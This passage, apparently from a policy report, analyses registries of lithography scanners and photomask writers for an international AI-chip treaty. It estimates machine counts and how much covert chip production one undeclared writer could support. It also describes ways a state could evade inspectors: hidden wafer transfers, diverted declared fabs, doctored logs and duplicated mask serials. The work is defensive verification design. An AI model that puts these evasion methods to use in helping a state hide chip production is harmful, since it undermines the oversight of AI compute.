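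Nikon, a Japanese company, is the only other established maker of immersion scanners, and there seems to be no public count of its machines. According to Boom's slides, ASML supplied 92% of the immersion capacity that chipmakers added, apparently since 2012, so Nikon presumably supplied most of the other 8%. If Nikon's machines were as fast as ASML's, 8% would be about 113 machines (1,300 × 8/92). The number could be higher because Nikon also sold immersion scanners before 2012, and its machines may be slower, so the same capacity would take more of them. A range of 100 to 300 seems reasonable and gives the worldwide total of 1,550 to 1,750.

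Most scanners are simpler "dry" DUV machines, which print without water. Boom put ASML's installed base at more than 6,000 systems, and subtracting the immersion scanners and about 260 EUV machines leaves some 4,400 dry ones. Many of these use light with a wavelength of 248 or 365 nm, which is too long for the critical layers of an AI chip. Scanners using those two wavelengths made up 73 of the 132 systems that ASML sold in the last quarter of 2024.

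Canon, also Japanese, competes with ASML and Nikon in dry machines. The Tom's Hardware article *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts ASML's share of the lithography market at about 83%. If ASML had also made 83% of the machines in use, there would be about 7,200 scanners in the world. The true number is probably higher, because market shares usually measure revenue and ASML's rivals sell mostly cheaper machines. A registry of every scanner would therefore have to track thousands of machines that matter little to an AI treaty.

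### Used scanners and upgrades

Scanners last a long time and are often resold. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, estimates that about 95% of the systems ASML sold in the previous 30 years are still in use, and says that many customers sell machines they no longer need. ASML itself resells some of them. It sold 28 used lithography systems in 2023 and 38 in 2024, compared with 421 and 380 new ones. In the first half of 2026, it sold 17 used and 153 new (ASML, 2026).

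Those figures leave out direct sales from one chipmaker to another and sales through dealers. ASML would often know about these sales anyway, because a new owner usually wants service, parts and software. An owner that wanted to stay hidden would have to do without that support.

Upgrades also complicate the count. ASML shipped some of its newest standard EUV scanners below full speed and later upgraded them in customers' fabs to 220 wafers per hour, 37% more than the previous model. It sells similar upgrades for immersion scanners. Two registries could therefore list the same number of machines but cover quite different amounts of production, so inspectors would need to record each machine's speed and update the record after an upgrade.

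### The makers of mask writers and their owners

Only two companies sell multi-beam mask writers, IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan. MarketPublishers' *Global Multi-beam Mask Writer Market Growth 2024-2030*, a summary of a commercial market study, puts IMS's market share above 75%. Such summaries rarely include the study's methods, but a large lead is plausible because IMS reached the market first.

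Intel bought IMS in the mid-2010s. In 2023 it sold about 20% of the company to the investment firm Bain Capital and about 10% to TSMC, and kept the rest. Intel and TSMC also run two of the most advanced mask shops, so a treaty body that requested IMS's delivery records would be getting them from a company partly owned by two of the chipmakers it inspects. The records may still be reliable, but inspectors should check them against export licenses, shipping documents and the buyers' own declarations.

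NuFlare, the main supplier of VSB writers, has been fully owned by the Japanese conglomerate Toshiba since 2020. JEOL, a publicly traded Japanese maker of electron microscopes, also sells VSB writers, mostly for older generations of chips. JEOL supplies the stages for IMS's machines too, so Japan has some control over both brands of multi-beam writer and nearly all new VSB machines. If Austria and Japan both required their companies to report every delivery, a registry would cover almost every new electron-beam mask writer made outside China.

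The world market for electron-beam mask writers was already concentrated in the 1990s, when an American firm, Etec Systems, had 80% to 90% of it, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Electron Beam Mask Drawing Machine*. Japanese companies then developed faster machines, partly through a joint research program that ran from 1995 to 1998, and NuFlare's predecessor brought out the EBM-3000 in 2000. Etec lost its dominant position within about a decade, so a treaty should not assume that today's two or three vendors will still be the only ones in 2040.

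A different group of companies makes laser writers. The best known are Mycronic in Sweden, Applied Materials in the United States and Heidelberg Instruments in Germany.

### Estimating the number of VSB writers

The best public data on VSB writers are seven years old. *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) collected anonymous answers from 11 captive and merchant mask makers for July 2018 to June 2019. The companies reported making 599,536 masks. VSB writers produced 30% of them, and the average VSB write time was 8.64 hours.

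These figures imply a number of machines:

VSB writers ≈ masks × VSB share × hours per mask / productive hours per writer

The 11 companies wrote about 180,000 masks on VSB machines, which took 1.55 million hours. A writer that runs 80% of the time has 7,008 productive hours a year, so the work required about 220 writers.

The 80% is an assumption. At 90% the companies would have needed about 200 writers, and at 60% about 300. Even 60% is plausible, because a machine that is ready to write may still be waiting for data or a mask blank, and customers pay for fast delivery, which is hard to provide without some idle writers. The survey also reported an average mask yield of about 94%. If the companies counted only good masks, the estimate at 80% rises to about 235, because the rejected masks also took up writing time.

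The survey did not cover every mask maker. Adding a quarter for the others, which is only a guess, gives a worldwide range of about 250 to 370 machines. That range is for 2019, and the number today could be higher or lower. Multi-beam writers have since taken over the hardest masks and some old VSB machines have gone out of service, but demand for masks has grown. Newer eBeam Initiative surveys collect experts' expectations and have not produced a comparable estimate of the number of machines.

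Only some of these writers could make the critical masks for a 7 nm chip. NuFlare's sales records by model would show how many, and a treaty body should ask for them before it decides which writers must be registered. Without those records, the safest course is to register every VSB writer and determine later which ones can make these masks.

The same survey allows a very rough estimate of the number of laser writers, which probably wrote nearly all of the other 420,000 masks. If each mask took two to four hours to write, which is also an assumption, the 11 companies needed 120 to 240 laser writers. Adding a quarter, as before, gives 150 to 300 worldwide. The number has probably risen since, because Jan Willis, a co-founder of the eBeam Initiative, wrote in an outlook for 2025 that mask shops were replacing laser writers and adding new ones.

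### Estimating the number of multi-beam writers

There is no comparable survey of multi-beam writers, so their number has to be estimated from market value. Global Info Research (2026), another commercial market study, valued the market for electron-beam lithography equipment and mask writers at $1.806 billion in 2025, with about 72% of it, or $1.3 billion, in multi-beam machines. IMS and NuFlare do not publish prices, but at an assumed $50 million to $80 million each, $1.3 billion would buy 16 to 26 machines a year.

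If deliveries rose steadily from two in 2016 to that level in 2025, the vendors delivered 90 to 140 machines over the ten years. This estimate depends on a weak market figure, an assumed price and an assumed growth path, so it shows only that the total is likely to be in the dozens or low hundreds.

The estimate of 90 to 140 multi-beam writers looks a little high when compared with the number of EUV scanners. It implies one writer for every two to four scanners. A writer that takes 10 hours per mask and works 80% of the time can write about 700 masks a year, or roughly 200 to 300 per scanner. That seems like a lot, even allowing for rejects (EUV mask yield was only 74% in the 2019 survey), test plates and the immersion masks that some shops now write on the same machines. The vendors may have delivered fewer than 90 writers, or shops may leave a good deal of capacity idle. A reasonable central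 guess is about 100, with a range of 60 to 140.

Public announcements cover very few of these machines. One is the machine delivered to Dresden in 2024, which Tekscend Photomask, a Japanese mask maker formerly called Toppan Photomask, described as the first MBMW-100 Flex that IMS had deployed. *Photronics installs first US merchant market multi-beam mask writer* (2025) reports that the American mask maker Photronics put another into production in Boise, Idaho, the first multi-beam writer at a merchant shop in the United States. Merchant shops have a reason to announce new machines, which attract customers, but captive shops, which probably own most of the multi-beam writers, do not.

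The number should keep growing. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, gave three reasons in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025). Chipmakers print more layers with EUV than they used to, they need extra copies of each EUV mask to use while others are being cleaned and checked, and EUV masks wear out quickly. All three increase the mask-writing time needed for each chip design.

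### Mask shops that serve advanced chips

Five chipmakers appear to be the main users of multi-beam writers. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026), an abstract from IMS, names Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC as manufacturers for which the technology is critical. All five have captive mask shops. Three merchant companies also matter for advanced masks.

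| Company | Type | Main location for advanced masks |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | captive | Taiwan |
| Samsung | captive | South Korea |
| Intel | captive | United States (California and Oregon) |
| SK hynix | captive | South Korea |
| Micron | captive | United States (Idaho) |
| Tekscend | merchant | Japan and Germany |
| Dai Nippon Printing | merchant | Japan |
| Photronics | merchant | United States, Taiwan and South Korea |

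TSMC, Samsung and Intel matter most to an AI treaty because they make advanced logic chips. SK hynix and Micron make memory, including high-bandwidth memory. Tekscend's German site is the Advanced Mask Technology Center in Dresden, a joint venture with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The merchant mask makers have many other plants, including some in China, where Chinese chipmakers and mask companies also run mask shops.

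If each chipmaker has one or two relevant sites and each merchant has one to three, there are 8 to 19 advanced mask shops outside China. A small inspectorate could visit all of them every year. Many more shops have VSB writers. If the 250 to 370 machines are in groups of four to eight, they occupy about 30 to 90 sites.

A treaty body could start the wider list by buying the *Photomask Market Characterization Report* (2026) from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association. The report covers captive and merchant production in seven regions. It includes suppliers' market shares, a list of the suppliers SEMI contacted and annual sales of mask equipment. A copy costs $2,500 for non-members. Inspectors could use it to see which large suppliers had failed to declare a shop, but it would not replace declarations, since SEMI relies on questionnaires that companies can ignore.

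### Captive shops and outsourcing

Most EUV masks come from captive shops. Chan-Uk Jeon, Tekscend's chief technology officer, who previously ran mask development at Samsung, told the 2025 panel that mask market figures somewhat underrepresent captive production. SEMI put 2024 mask revenue at $5.561 billion, but captive shops do not sell their masks, so any value assigned to those masks is an estimate. Jeon said nobody knows the price of the most advanced development masks.

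Records are also harder to verify at captive shops because these shops don't sell their masks. When a merchant shop delivers a mask, inspectors can compare the shop's files with the customer's order, invoice and shipping record. When a captive shop delivers a mask to another department, the same company keeps all the records. Inspectors would therefore need to rely more on the machines themselves at captive shops, which make the finest masks.

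Chipmakers are moving some of their other mask work to merchants. *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says* (Wang, November 2026) reports that memory makers long hesitated to send sensitive masks outside for fear of losing intellectual property, but that AI demand and a capacity shortage are changing this. According to Tekscend, they are outsourcing more of their conventional masks but keeping the most advanced EUV masks in-house.

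Tekscend benefits from this trend and so has a reason to overstate it, but the division of labor makes sense because EUV masks reveal the most about a chipmaker's newest products. Jeon also noted that owning a mask shop helps a chipmaker use curved patterns, because the people who correct the pattern, print the wafers and make the masks have to work closely together.

Outsourcing could affect the two routes to an AI chip differently, with EUV masks staying in a few captive shops and more masks for immersion scanners coming from merchants with plants in many countries. Wang's report is about memory, and conventional masks include many coarse ones, so it is not evidence that masks for 7 nm processors are moving to merchants. But merchants that take on this work will probably buy more writers, and they could later use them to make masks for processors.

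### Old, resold and dual-use writers

New mask writers are easy to count because so few companies deliver them. Older VSB writers are harder to count because a vendor has less reason to know where the remaining machines are once it stops supporting a model. Tekscend Photomask announced in 2025 that it had bought a Mycronic laser writer for its plant in Corbeil, France, partly to replace tools that had reached the end of their lives. Companies making such announcements usually don't say where the old machines went.

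There seem to be no public figures on the resale of mask writers comparable to ASML's for scanners. The trade is probably small because there are few machines and few buyers. It still matters to a registry, since a few missing writers would be a larger share of the total than the same number of missing scanners.

Some VSB writers are new. NuFlare has developed the EBM-8000P, a VSB writer for less advanced chips, based on the older EBM-8000. One version matches the original machine, and the other uses larger shots to write masks for 45 to 20 nm chips faster. A rule that treated VSB writers as a shrinking stock of old machines would therefore miss new deliveries, including deliveries of a machine that could write 7 nm masks slowly.

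Many writers make masks for ordinary products such as car chips, power electronics and sensors. The same VSB machines, often in the same shops, could write masks for an AI chip made with immersion lithography. Inspectors would lose nothing important by excluding the laser writers that make masks for display screens.

Research machines are the hardest group to classify. Universities and laboratories use electron-beam systems to draw small test patterns on wafers, and some of these systems can also write masks. Vistec, a German company that sells such machines, has installed a double-digit number at plants that make chips from compound semiconductors rather than plain silicon, according to Laser Focus World's *Vistec Showcases Momentum in E-Beam Lithography for Photonics and Advanced Semiconductor Applications* (2026). Most laboratory systems are far too slow to write a full set of critical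 masks. A registry could exclude those below a certain writing speed and placement accuracy, but it would have to include the faster ones even if their owners had never made a mask.

Names can mislead too. ASML's annual report describes growing interest in its "multibeam" system, which inspects wafers with several electron beams and does not write masks. The eBeam Initiative's (2025) membership list includes an American company called Multibeam Corporation, whose machines draw directly on wafers. A customs officer who searched shipping records for "multi-beam" would find both of these kinds of machine as well as mask writers, so the registry should define the equipment it covers by what it can do.

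### Comparing the options

The table gives estimates for the end of 2025, with two exceptions. The total for all scanners is for late 2024, and the VSB and laser figures are based on the 2019 survey. EUV scanners run in production fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland, and in research centers in Belgium and the Netherlands. At an average of about 15 machines per site, they would occupy around 20 sites. The table assumes 10 to 15 immersion scanners per fab. The country figure for multi-beam writers excludes China and includes Austria, where IMS builds and tests its machines. The site and country figures for the larger groups are rough guesses.

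| What the registry covers | Machines | Main vendors | Sites | Countries or territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | about 320 | ASML | about 20 | 7 |
| EUV and immersion scanners | 1,900 to 2,100 | ASML, Nikon | 100 to 200 | 12 to 15 |
| All scanners | more than 7,200 | ASML, Nikon, Canon | several hundred | more than 20 |
| Multi-beam writers | about 100 (60 to 140) | IMS, NuFlare | 10 to 20 | 6 |
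| Multi-beam and VSB writers | 310 to 510 | IMS, NuFlare, JEOL | 30 to 90 | 10 to 15 |
| All mask writers, including laser | 460 to 810 | the same three, Mycronic, Applied Materials, Heidelberg Instruments | 50 to 120 | 15 to 20 |

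## How much secret chip production could one undeclared mask writer support?

One undeclared writer could probably make the critical masks for about eight secret production lines, each starting 10,000 wafers a month. Their combined 80,000 wafers a month would match the capacity at 7 nm and below that *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts for SMIC in 2027. Those lines would also need 24 to 40 immersion scanners, so a violator would almost certainly run short of scanners before masks.

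### Writing the masks

About 80 masks is a reasonable estimate for a processor like Huawei's Ascend 910C, which is made at 7 nm on immersion scanners without EUV. Kasprowicz's *EUV Mask Technology and Economics*, a presentation from the mask maker Photronics, estimated that a typical 7 nm design would need more than 80 masks if the fab used only optical lithography. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, ten mask makers reported an average of 76 masks per set for chips from 7 nm to just under 11 nm, in data from mid-2016 to mid-2017.

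Only some of those masks need an electron-beam writer. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that about a dozen critical layers of a 7 nm chip need two to four exposures each on immersion scanners, which implies 24 to 48 critical masks. A SemiWiki forum post, based on images of an opened SMIC chip, suggests that the two finest wiring layers take four masks each, one for the lines and three to cut them. If the other ten layers take two masks each, the total is 28, and the example uses 30.

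The writing time per set is then:

writer hours per set = critical masks × hours per mask / share of masks that pass

At 10 hours per mask, 30 masks take 300 hours if none fail. A new and secretive shop would probably fall short of the 94% average yield in the survey by Fujimura and Willis, at least on its hardest masks. Assuming 75% pass, the shop has to write 40 masks to get a set of 30 good ones, which takes 400 hours. A writer that runs 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, could make 17 sets a year.

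| | Favorable | Central | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical masks per set | 24 | 30 | 48 |
| Hours per mask | 9 | 10 | 24 |
| Share that pass | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| Writer hours per set | 230 | 400 | 2,304 |
| Sets per year | 30 | 17 | 3 |

Even in the unfavorable case, the mask writer could produce three sets a year, and a secret program might need only one design. The first version of a chip often has mistakes, so the program might have to write several sets before it gets one worth using. Four attempts would take 1,600 hours in the central case, or about 12 weeks.

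The set also includes about 50 coarser masks. If the state wrote these on the electron-beam writer instead of a laser writer, each set would take another 266 hours (at an assumed 5 hours per mask, with 94% passing), and the yearly total would fall from 17 sets to 10.

### Printing the wafers

Each wafer is normally exposed once with each mask in the set, so it needs about 80 exposures. This estimate assumes that 40 of them need an immersion scanner (the 30 critical ones and 10 others). Older dry scanners can print the rest. A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month then needs 400,000 immersion exposures a month.

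Kasprowicz assumed that an immersion scanner makes 250 exposures an hour and runs 90% of the time, or 5,400 exposures a day. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* advertises more than 6,000 wafers a day for its newest machines. A hidden line would probably process far fewer, because it would have no help from ASML and would lose time to repairs and reprinting wafers.

ASML's planning rule for EUV scanners suggests that actual output might be about half the theoretical maximum. According to AnandTech's *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019*, one scanner can print one EUV layer on about 45,000 wafers a month, whereas a scanner that printed 125 wafers an hour without stopping would print 90,000. At the same ratio, a scanner with a maximum of 250 wafers an hour would make 3,000 exposures a day, or 90,000 a month.

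The line needs five immersion scanners at the slower rate (4.4, rounded up) and three at Kasprowicz's rate. If the state had no dry scanners and printed all 80 layers on immersion machines, it would need five to nine.

The American Enterprise Institute's figures lead to a similar estimate. The institute puts the theoretical maximum for one scanner at 2.4 million exposures a year, enough for 30,000 wafers with 80 exposures each. A line that starts 120,000 wafers a year would need four scanners running nonstop.

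The number of chips depends on the size of the die, the piece of silicon that the fab cuts from the wafer. A 910C contains two dies of the type used in the earlier 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* gives the dimensions of that die as 21.32 by 31.22 mm, an area of about 666 mm². A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

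Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The result is about 80 dies per wafer.

Many of the 80 dies on a wafer will not work. TrendForce cites a Financial Times report that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier. If those figures refer to working dies, each wafer produces 16 to 32 of them. Yield falls exponentially with die area, according to the research group Epoch AI. In its example, a process with a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip has a 12% yield for an 800 mm² die. The same calculation gives 18% for a 666 mm² die, close to the lower reported figure.

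With two dies per chip, 120,000 wafers a year contain enough good dies for 0.96 million to 1.92 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80% survive packaging, which leaves about 770,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026. A secret line with three to five immersion scanners could therefore make at least half as many AI chips a year as Huawei makes openly.

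Memory would probably limit production before lithography did. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, and a secret program would have to make it, divert it or buy it illegally. The program could instead use slower memory, as Epoch AI thinks Huawei does in one version of the Ascend 950. So the chip estimate is best read as an upper limit for a line of this size.

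### Mask wear and spare copies

Light and repeated cleaning slowly damage a mask, so a production line needs replacements. Chipmakers rarely publish how many wafers a mask lasts for. AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update* reported only that TSMC expected its EUV masks to last roughly as long as its DUV masks by 2021.

One writer could probably supply the whole line, even though we have no figure for how long masks last. The writer can make 17 mask sets a year and the line prints 120,000 wafers a year, so the writer would fall behind only if masks wore out after fewer than about 7,000 wafers, or three weeks of production. Replacing every critical mask that often would make 7 nm multi-patterning prohibitively expensive, and SMIC's continued production suggests that masks last much longer.

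The line would not need many copies of each mask to keep its scanners busy either. At 3,000 exposures a day, each mask would print 10,000 wafers a month in 3.3 days of scanner time. The fab would need a second copy mainly for when the first is dirty or damaged. At the $165,000 that Kasprowicz assumed for an immersion mask, 30 spares would cost about $5 million, compared with $70 million for one immersion scanner.

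If the line keeps two copies of each critical mask and replaces both once a year, which is again an assumption, it uses two sets a year. Writing them takes 800 hours, or about six weeks. The writer could therefore supply eight such lines, which gives the figure of 80,000 wafers a month. In the unfavorable case, it could still supply one line.

### An AI chip made with EUV

The result is similar for a 5 nm chip made with EUV. *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5* (McLellan, 2020) estimates that TSMC's 5 nm process uses about 75 masks, more than ten of them EUV, and would need over 100 without EUV.

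This estimate assumes that a mask set includes 12 EUV masks and 20 fine immersion masks. The eBeam Initiative (2020) reported an average write time of 12.14 hours for masks written on multi-beam machines and an EUV mask yield of 91%, up from 74% the year before. At the 74% yield, the 12 EUV masks take 197 hours, including rewrites. At 10 hours each and a 75% yield, the 20 immersion masks take 267 hours. The total is 464 hours per set, so one multi-beam writer could make 15 sets a year.

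By ASML's rule, printing 12 EUV layers on 10,000 wafers a month takes 2.7 scanners, so the line needs three. It also needs two or three immersion scanners if about 25 layers use them. The total is about the same as for the 7 nm line, but the three EUV machines, which only ASML sells, would be far harder to obtain secretly.

Mask wear is a bigger uncertainty. TSMC's forecast may have been optimistic, since in 2025 Levinson still described EUV masks as wearing out quickly. But at 15 sets a year, the writer could replace every mask after 8,000 wafers.

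### How hidden output grows

The central estimates for the 7 nm chip can be combined in one formula:

hidden wafers per month = the smaller of (S × 2,250) and (M × 80,000)

S is the number of immersion scanners available to the program, and M is the number of undeclared mask writers. Each scanner makes 90,000 exposures a month and each wafer needs 40, so each scanner adds 2,250 wafers a month. With one writer, output rises in proportion to the number of scanners until there are about 36. Below that number, a second writer is useful only as a backup.

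If inspectors miss one scanner, the production they miss is limited to 2,250 wafers a month, which could still become roughly 170,000 to 350,000 packaged chips a year. If they miss a mask writer, they lose the mask check for the whole program, however large it becomes.

The world has only four to seven times as many EUV and immersion scanners as electron-beam writers because commercial mask shops serve thousands of chip designs, many of which go into production in small numbers. A secret AI program could print one or two designs for years, so each writer could support more scanners.

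A mask shop's files can show which chip a customer intends to make, but not how many, because the same mask set could print 1,000 wafers or 100,000. A treaty that caps the number of AI chips therefore needs information from the scanners, whose logs can show how many exposures they made. The exposure count alone doesn't distinguish phone chips from AI processors, so mask records could be more useful for a treaty that bans certain designs.

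### The chance of missing a machine

Suppose a registry should list n machines and inspectors have the same small chance, p, of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of missing any given machine, is 0.1%, the chance of missing at least one is 33% for 400 electron-beam writers and 86% for 2,000 EUV and immersion scanners. But a line making 10,000 wafers a month needs three to five scanners, so one missed scanner is not enough to run it. The table therefore compares the chance of missing one writer with the chance of missing three to five scanners.

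| Chance of missing any given machine | At least 1 of 400 writers | At least 3 of 2,000 scanners | At least 5 of 2,000 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 87% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.02% | 8% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

If inspectors often miss machines, the writer registry is modestly better because there are fewer writers than scanners to miss. The scanner registry is much safer when inspectors rarely miss any, since a violator needs several scanners to go undetected at once. It is also somewhat safer than the table indicates, because five missed scanners in five different countries would not form a production line.

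The comparison assumes that inspectors are equally good at finding mask writers and scanners. Mask writers are at fewer sites, but old variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writers are probably harder to trace than scanners.

### Machines hidden on purpose

The formula suits accidental misses, such as a lost delivery record. A government that wants to cheat will choose which machines to hide and work hard to hide them. Suppose it has a 20% chance of hiding any given machine, whether a writer or a scanner. If each attempt is independent, its chance of hiding five scanners is only 0.03% (0.2⁵).

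That second number is far too reassuring, because one scheme can hide many machines. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes how Chinese companies got around US export controls. An overhead track that could carry wafers connected two SMIC buildings. One building was on the US government's list of restricted companies, while the other could import equipment for making older chips. Companies could also have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab.

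These are cases of evading export controls, and a treaty registry with regular inspections would be harder to evade. The warehouse trick would fail if inspectors checked each scanner's location. The overhead track might still work, because only the wafers would move and every scanner would stay where the registry listed it. It would also hide the use of five scanners about as easily as the use of one.

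A simple way to include this is to add a chance, c, that a single scheme hides everything:

chance of hiding k machines = c + (1 − c) × qᵏ

Here q is the chance of hiding one machine when there is no such scheme. If c is 5% and q is 20%, values chosen only for illustration, the chance of hiding one writer is 24% and the chance of hiding five scanners is 5%. The scanner registry is still better by a factor of about five, compared with more than 600 under the assumption of independence. Requiring more scanners barely helps, because the chance of hiding them all cannot fall below c.

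Combining the two registries would help most if a state had to evade each one in a different way. It would help much less if the same front company could buy both the writer and the scanners.

### Whether a writer is useless on its own

A hidden writer is harmless without a hidden mask shop, and some might say without a hidden fab too, but the need for a mask shop is not very reassuring. *EUV Reticles at the Inflection Point*, an account from Intel's mask operation by Sayan, Rodriguez and colleagues, describes inspection, repair and measurement as closely connected parts of mask making. A secret shop could not skip inspection for a chip like the 910C, because the die fills 78% of the printable area and each mask holds only one copy.

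But the mask shop could be small. Supplying one production line with two mask sets a year would mean writing about 80 critical masks, so one machine of each kind would probably be enough. If a registry listed only mask writers, the state could still buy the other machines openly.

The fab is a much bigger obstacle. Besides scanners, it needs machines to etch, deposit and clean films, and a steady supply of wafers, chemicals and power. Koopmanschap and Barten argued that such plants are too large and complex to hide today. The three to five immersion scanners estimated here are fewer than an ordinary fab has, so their argument would have to depend mainly on the rest of the plant. If they are right, an undeclared mask writer would have no secret fab to supply.

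Instead of hiding a fab, the state could declare one that makes 28 nm chips, register all its scanners and secretly print AI chips there with masks from the undeclared writer. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues consider ASML's NXT:1980 scanners, which Chinese fabs have been able to import, capable of making 7 nm-class logic. A fab with 10 to 15 immersion scanners would have to divert about a third of them to start 10,000 AI wafers a month. It would also need etching and deposition equipment good enough for multi-patterning, which a plant built only for 28 nm chips might lack.

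In that case a scanner registry that recorded only locations would not reveal the diversion. Inspectors would have to check which masks the scanners were using, or test samples of the finished wafers. A complete registry of mask writers would make the diversion harder, because the fab would have to get its masks from a shop that inspectors visit, but a single unregistered writer would be enough for the fab to avoid that check.

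## What could inspectors learn inside a registered mask shop?

A mask shop needs the complete pattern of every mask it makes, so inspectors with full access could learn a lot about a chip before anyone manufactures it. Chipmakers are unlikely to allow such access. With only mask counts, machine logs and coarse images, inspectors could probably identify a processor with dies as large as those in Huawei's Ascend 910C, but they could easily miss one assembled from several small dies. They would also depend heavily on the shop's own records.

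### The records a mask leaves

Every mask starts with an order. SEMI's *Specification of Data Structures for Photomask Orders*, which SEMI lists as inactive but still valid for use, defines a common format for placing orders and returning the measured results to the customer. An order typically names the customer, the layers, the type of blank and the accuracy each mask needs, so an inspector could count the masks in a set and see how many are critical without opening a layout. A set of about 80 masks with 30 critical ones suggests a 7 nm chip made on immersion scanners.

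A shop could name a false customer in an order or describe a processor as a test chip. The technical part of the order is harder to fake because the shop's machines use it. The patent *Network-based photomask data entry interface and instruction generator for manufacturing photomasks* describes software that turns the customer's specification into instructions for converting the pattern and controlling the equipment. A false specification would produce the wrong mask, so a cheating shop would have to keep a second, hidden set of orders. Inspectors could ask customers for their copies, but that helps only if the customer is honest.

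The shop also converts the customer's pattern into several formats, including one for the writer and another for the inspection machine, according to Liu, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancement of mask data verification with Smart-MRC and machine learning*. These files contain every shape on the mask. A shop could deceive inspectors by showing them the file for a harmless chip and writing a different one, so inspectors would have to compare the file with the finished mask. Small mismatches are normal, as Liu and colleagues note that two conversion programs can produce slightly different patterns from the same input. They trained a neural network to classify these discrepancies. A substituted chip would differ almost everywhere, so the small mismatches would not hide it.

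The writer's job log records when each plate went in, which pattern the machine drew and at what dose. An inspector could add up the hours and look for gaps. If a shop reported that its writer ran for 80% of the year when it ran for 90%, the shop would hide 876 hours, slightly more than the 800 a year that one secret 7 nm line needed in the earlier example. It could easily attribute those hours to maintenance, test plates or waiting.

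The shop could also edit the log. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists doctored logs as a way to defeat inspections of data centers, and they would work in a mask shop too. Inspectors would want their own count of the plates entering the writer, perhaps from a sealed camera at the loading port. The International Atomic Energy Agency already puts uniquely numbered seals on nuclear material to show whether anyone has tampered with it.

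Inspection images are better evidence of what is on a mask, because a machine takes them from the finished plate. But a shop might store only the images of defects, since an image of the full patterned area would take up about 5.5 terabytes, assuming 50 nm per pixel and one byte per pixel. It could also file images of a different mask instead. Inspectors could avoid both problems by watching the shop scan the plate again.

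A serial number or barcode on the plate links these records together. *Order Support*, a page from the mask maker Toppan (now Tekscend), says customers can track their masks through its factories online, so some tracking data leaves the shop. In a fab, inspectors could read the number on a mask beside a lithography scanner and check that a registered shop made it. A cheat could put the same number on two plates, but inspectors could catch this by comparing the plate with measurements taken when the shop made the original, since the tiny errors in where features land should differ between plates.

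The last record is the shipping document, which names the fab that receives the mask. A shop could hide a mask by leaving it out of its records or listing it as scrap. A writer that makes 700 masks a year with a 6% reject rate produces about 42 rejects, more than the 30 critical masks in the example set. Inspectors should therefore insist on seeing rejected plates before the shop destroys them.

Random checks would be more reliable than paperwork. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors test a few randomly selected chips to confirm that a fab is making the intended design, and inspectors could do the same with masks. Suppose 80 of a writer's 700 jobs in a year belong to a secret program, which is two sets including rejects. If inspectors choose 20 jobs at random and examine each plate as it leaves the writer, the chance of picking at least one secret mask is:

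1 − (620 / 700)²⁰ ≈ 91%

Inspectors would have to choose from all of the shop's jobs, including any it calls tests, and recognize the mask when they saw it.

### Recognizing an AI chip

Inspectors can measure a chip's die from a single mask. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has an 814 mm² die, 95% of the largest area a standard scanner can print at once. Each of the 910C's dies fills 78% of that area. A mask for a 137 mm² phone chip has room for up to six copies. But some processors for servers, network switches and computer games are also very large, so inspectors can use die size only to decide where to look more closely.

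AI processors also contain many copies of the same arithmetic block. The full H100 design has 144 identical cores, and the repetition would be visible on a single mask for the transistors or the lower wiring. But gaming processors have repeated cores too. To find out what a block does, inspectors would need several masks, because the transistor layer shows where the transistors are but not how they are connected. Even then the work is difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a closely related task, checking whether a scanned hardware layout matches the code that describes the design, as an open research problem.

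A complete mask set would still not settle how fast the chip is. For a chip that does arithmetic in fixed arrays, the peak rate is:

operations per second = 2 × multiply-add units × clock rate

Google's first AI processor, the TPU, had 65,536 arithmetic units and ran at 700 million cycles per second, which gives about 92 trillion operations per second. Inspectors could in principle count the units from the masks, but they would have to estimate the clock rate or measure it on a finished chip. A treaty that defines AI chips by performance would therefore be harder to enforce in a mask shop than one that defines them by die area or the number of arithmetic units.

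The memory interface is a more specific clue. A stack of high-bandwidth memory has 1,024 data connections, or 2,048 in the newest generation, while an ordinary graphics memory chip has 32. A processor that uses these stacks needs dense strips of contacts along its edges. The contacts are large, so a shop would probably write their masks on a laser writer. If a registry leaves out laser writers, inspectors may never see the masks that show the contacts most clearly. The circuits beneath the contacts should still be recognizable on the critical masks. A chip with slower memory would lack this clue.

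Inspectors could easily narrow down a chip's manufacturing generation from its masks, but identifying it exactly is hard. An EUV mask is a mirror, so an inspector can tell it from a DUV mask at a glance. A single immersion DUV mask is less informative because its lines can be equally fine for 10 nm and 7 nm chips. If a layer's pattern is split between two masks, inspectors have to overlay them to find the final spacing. If the fab doubles the lines by growing film on the sides of ridges, the final spacing is not on any mask, and inspectors would have to infer it from the masks that cut the lines.

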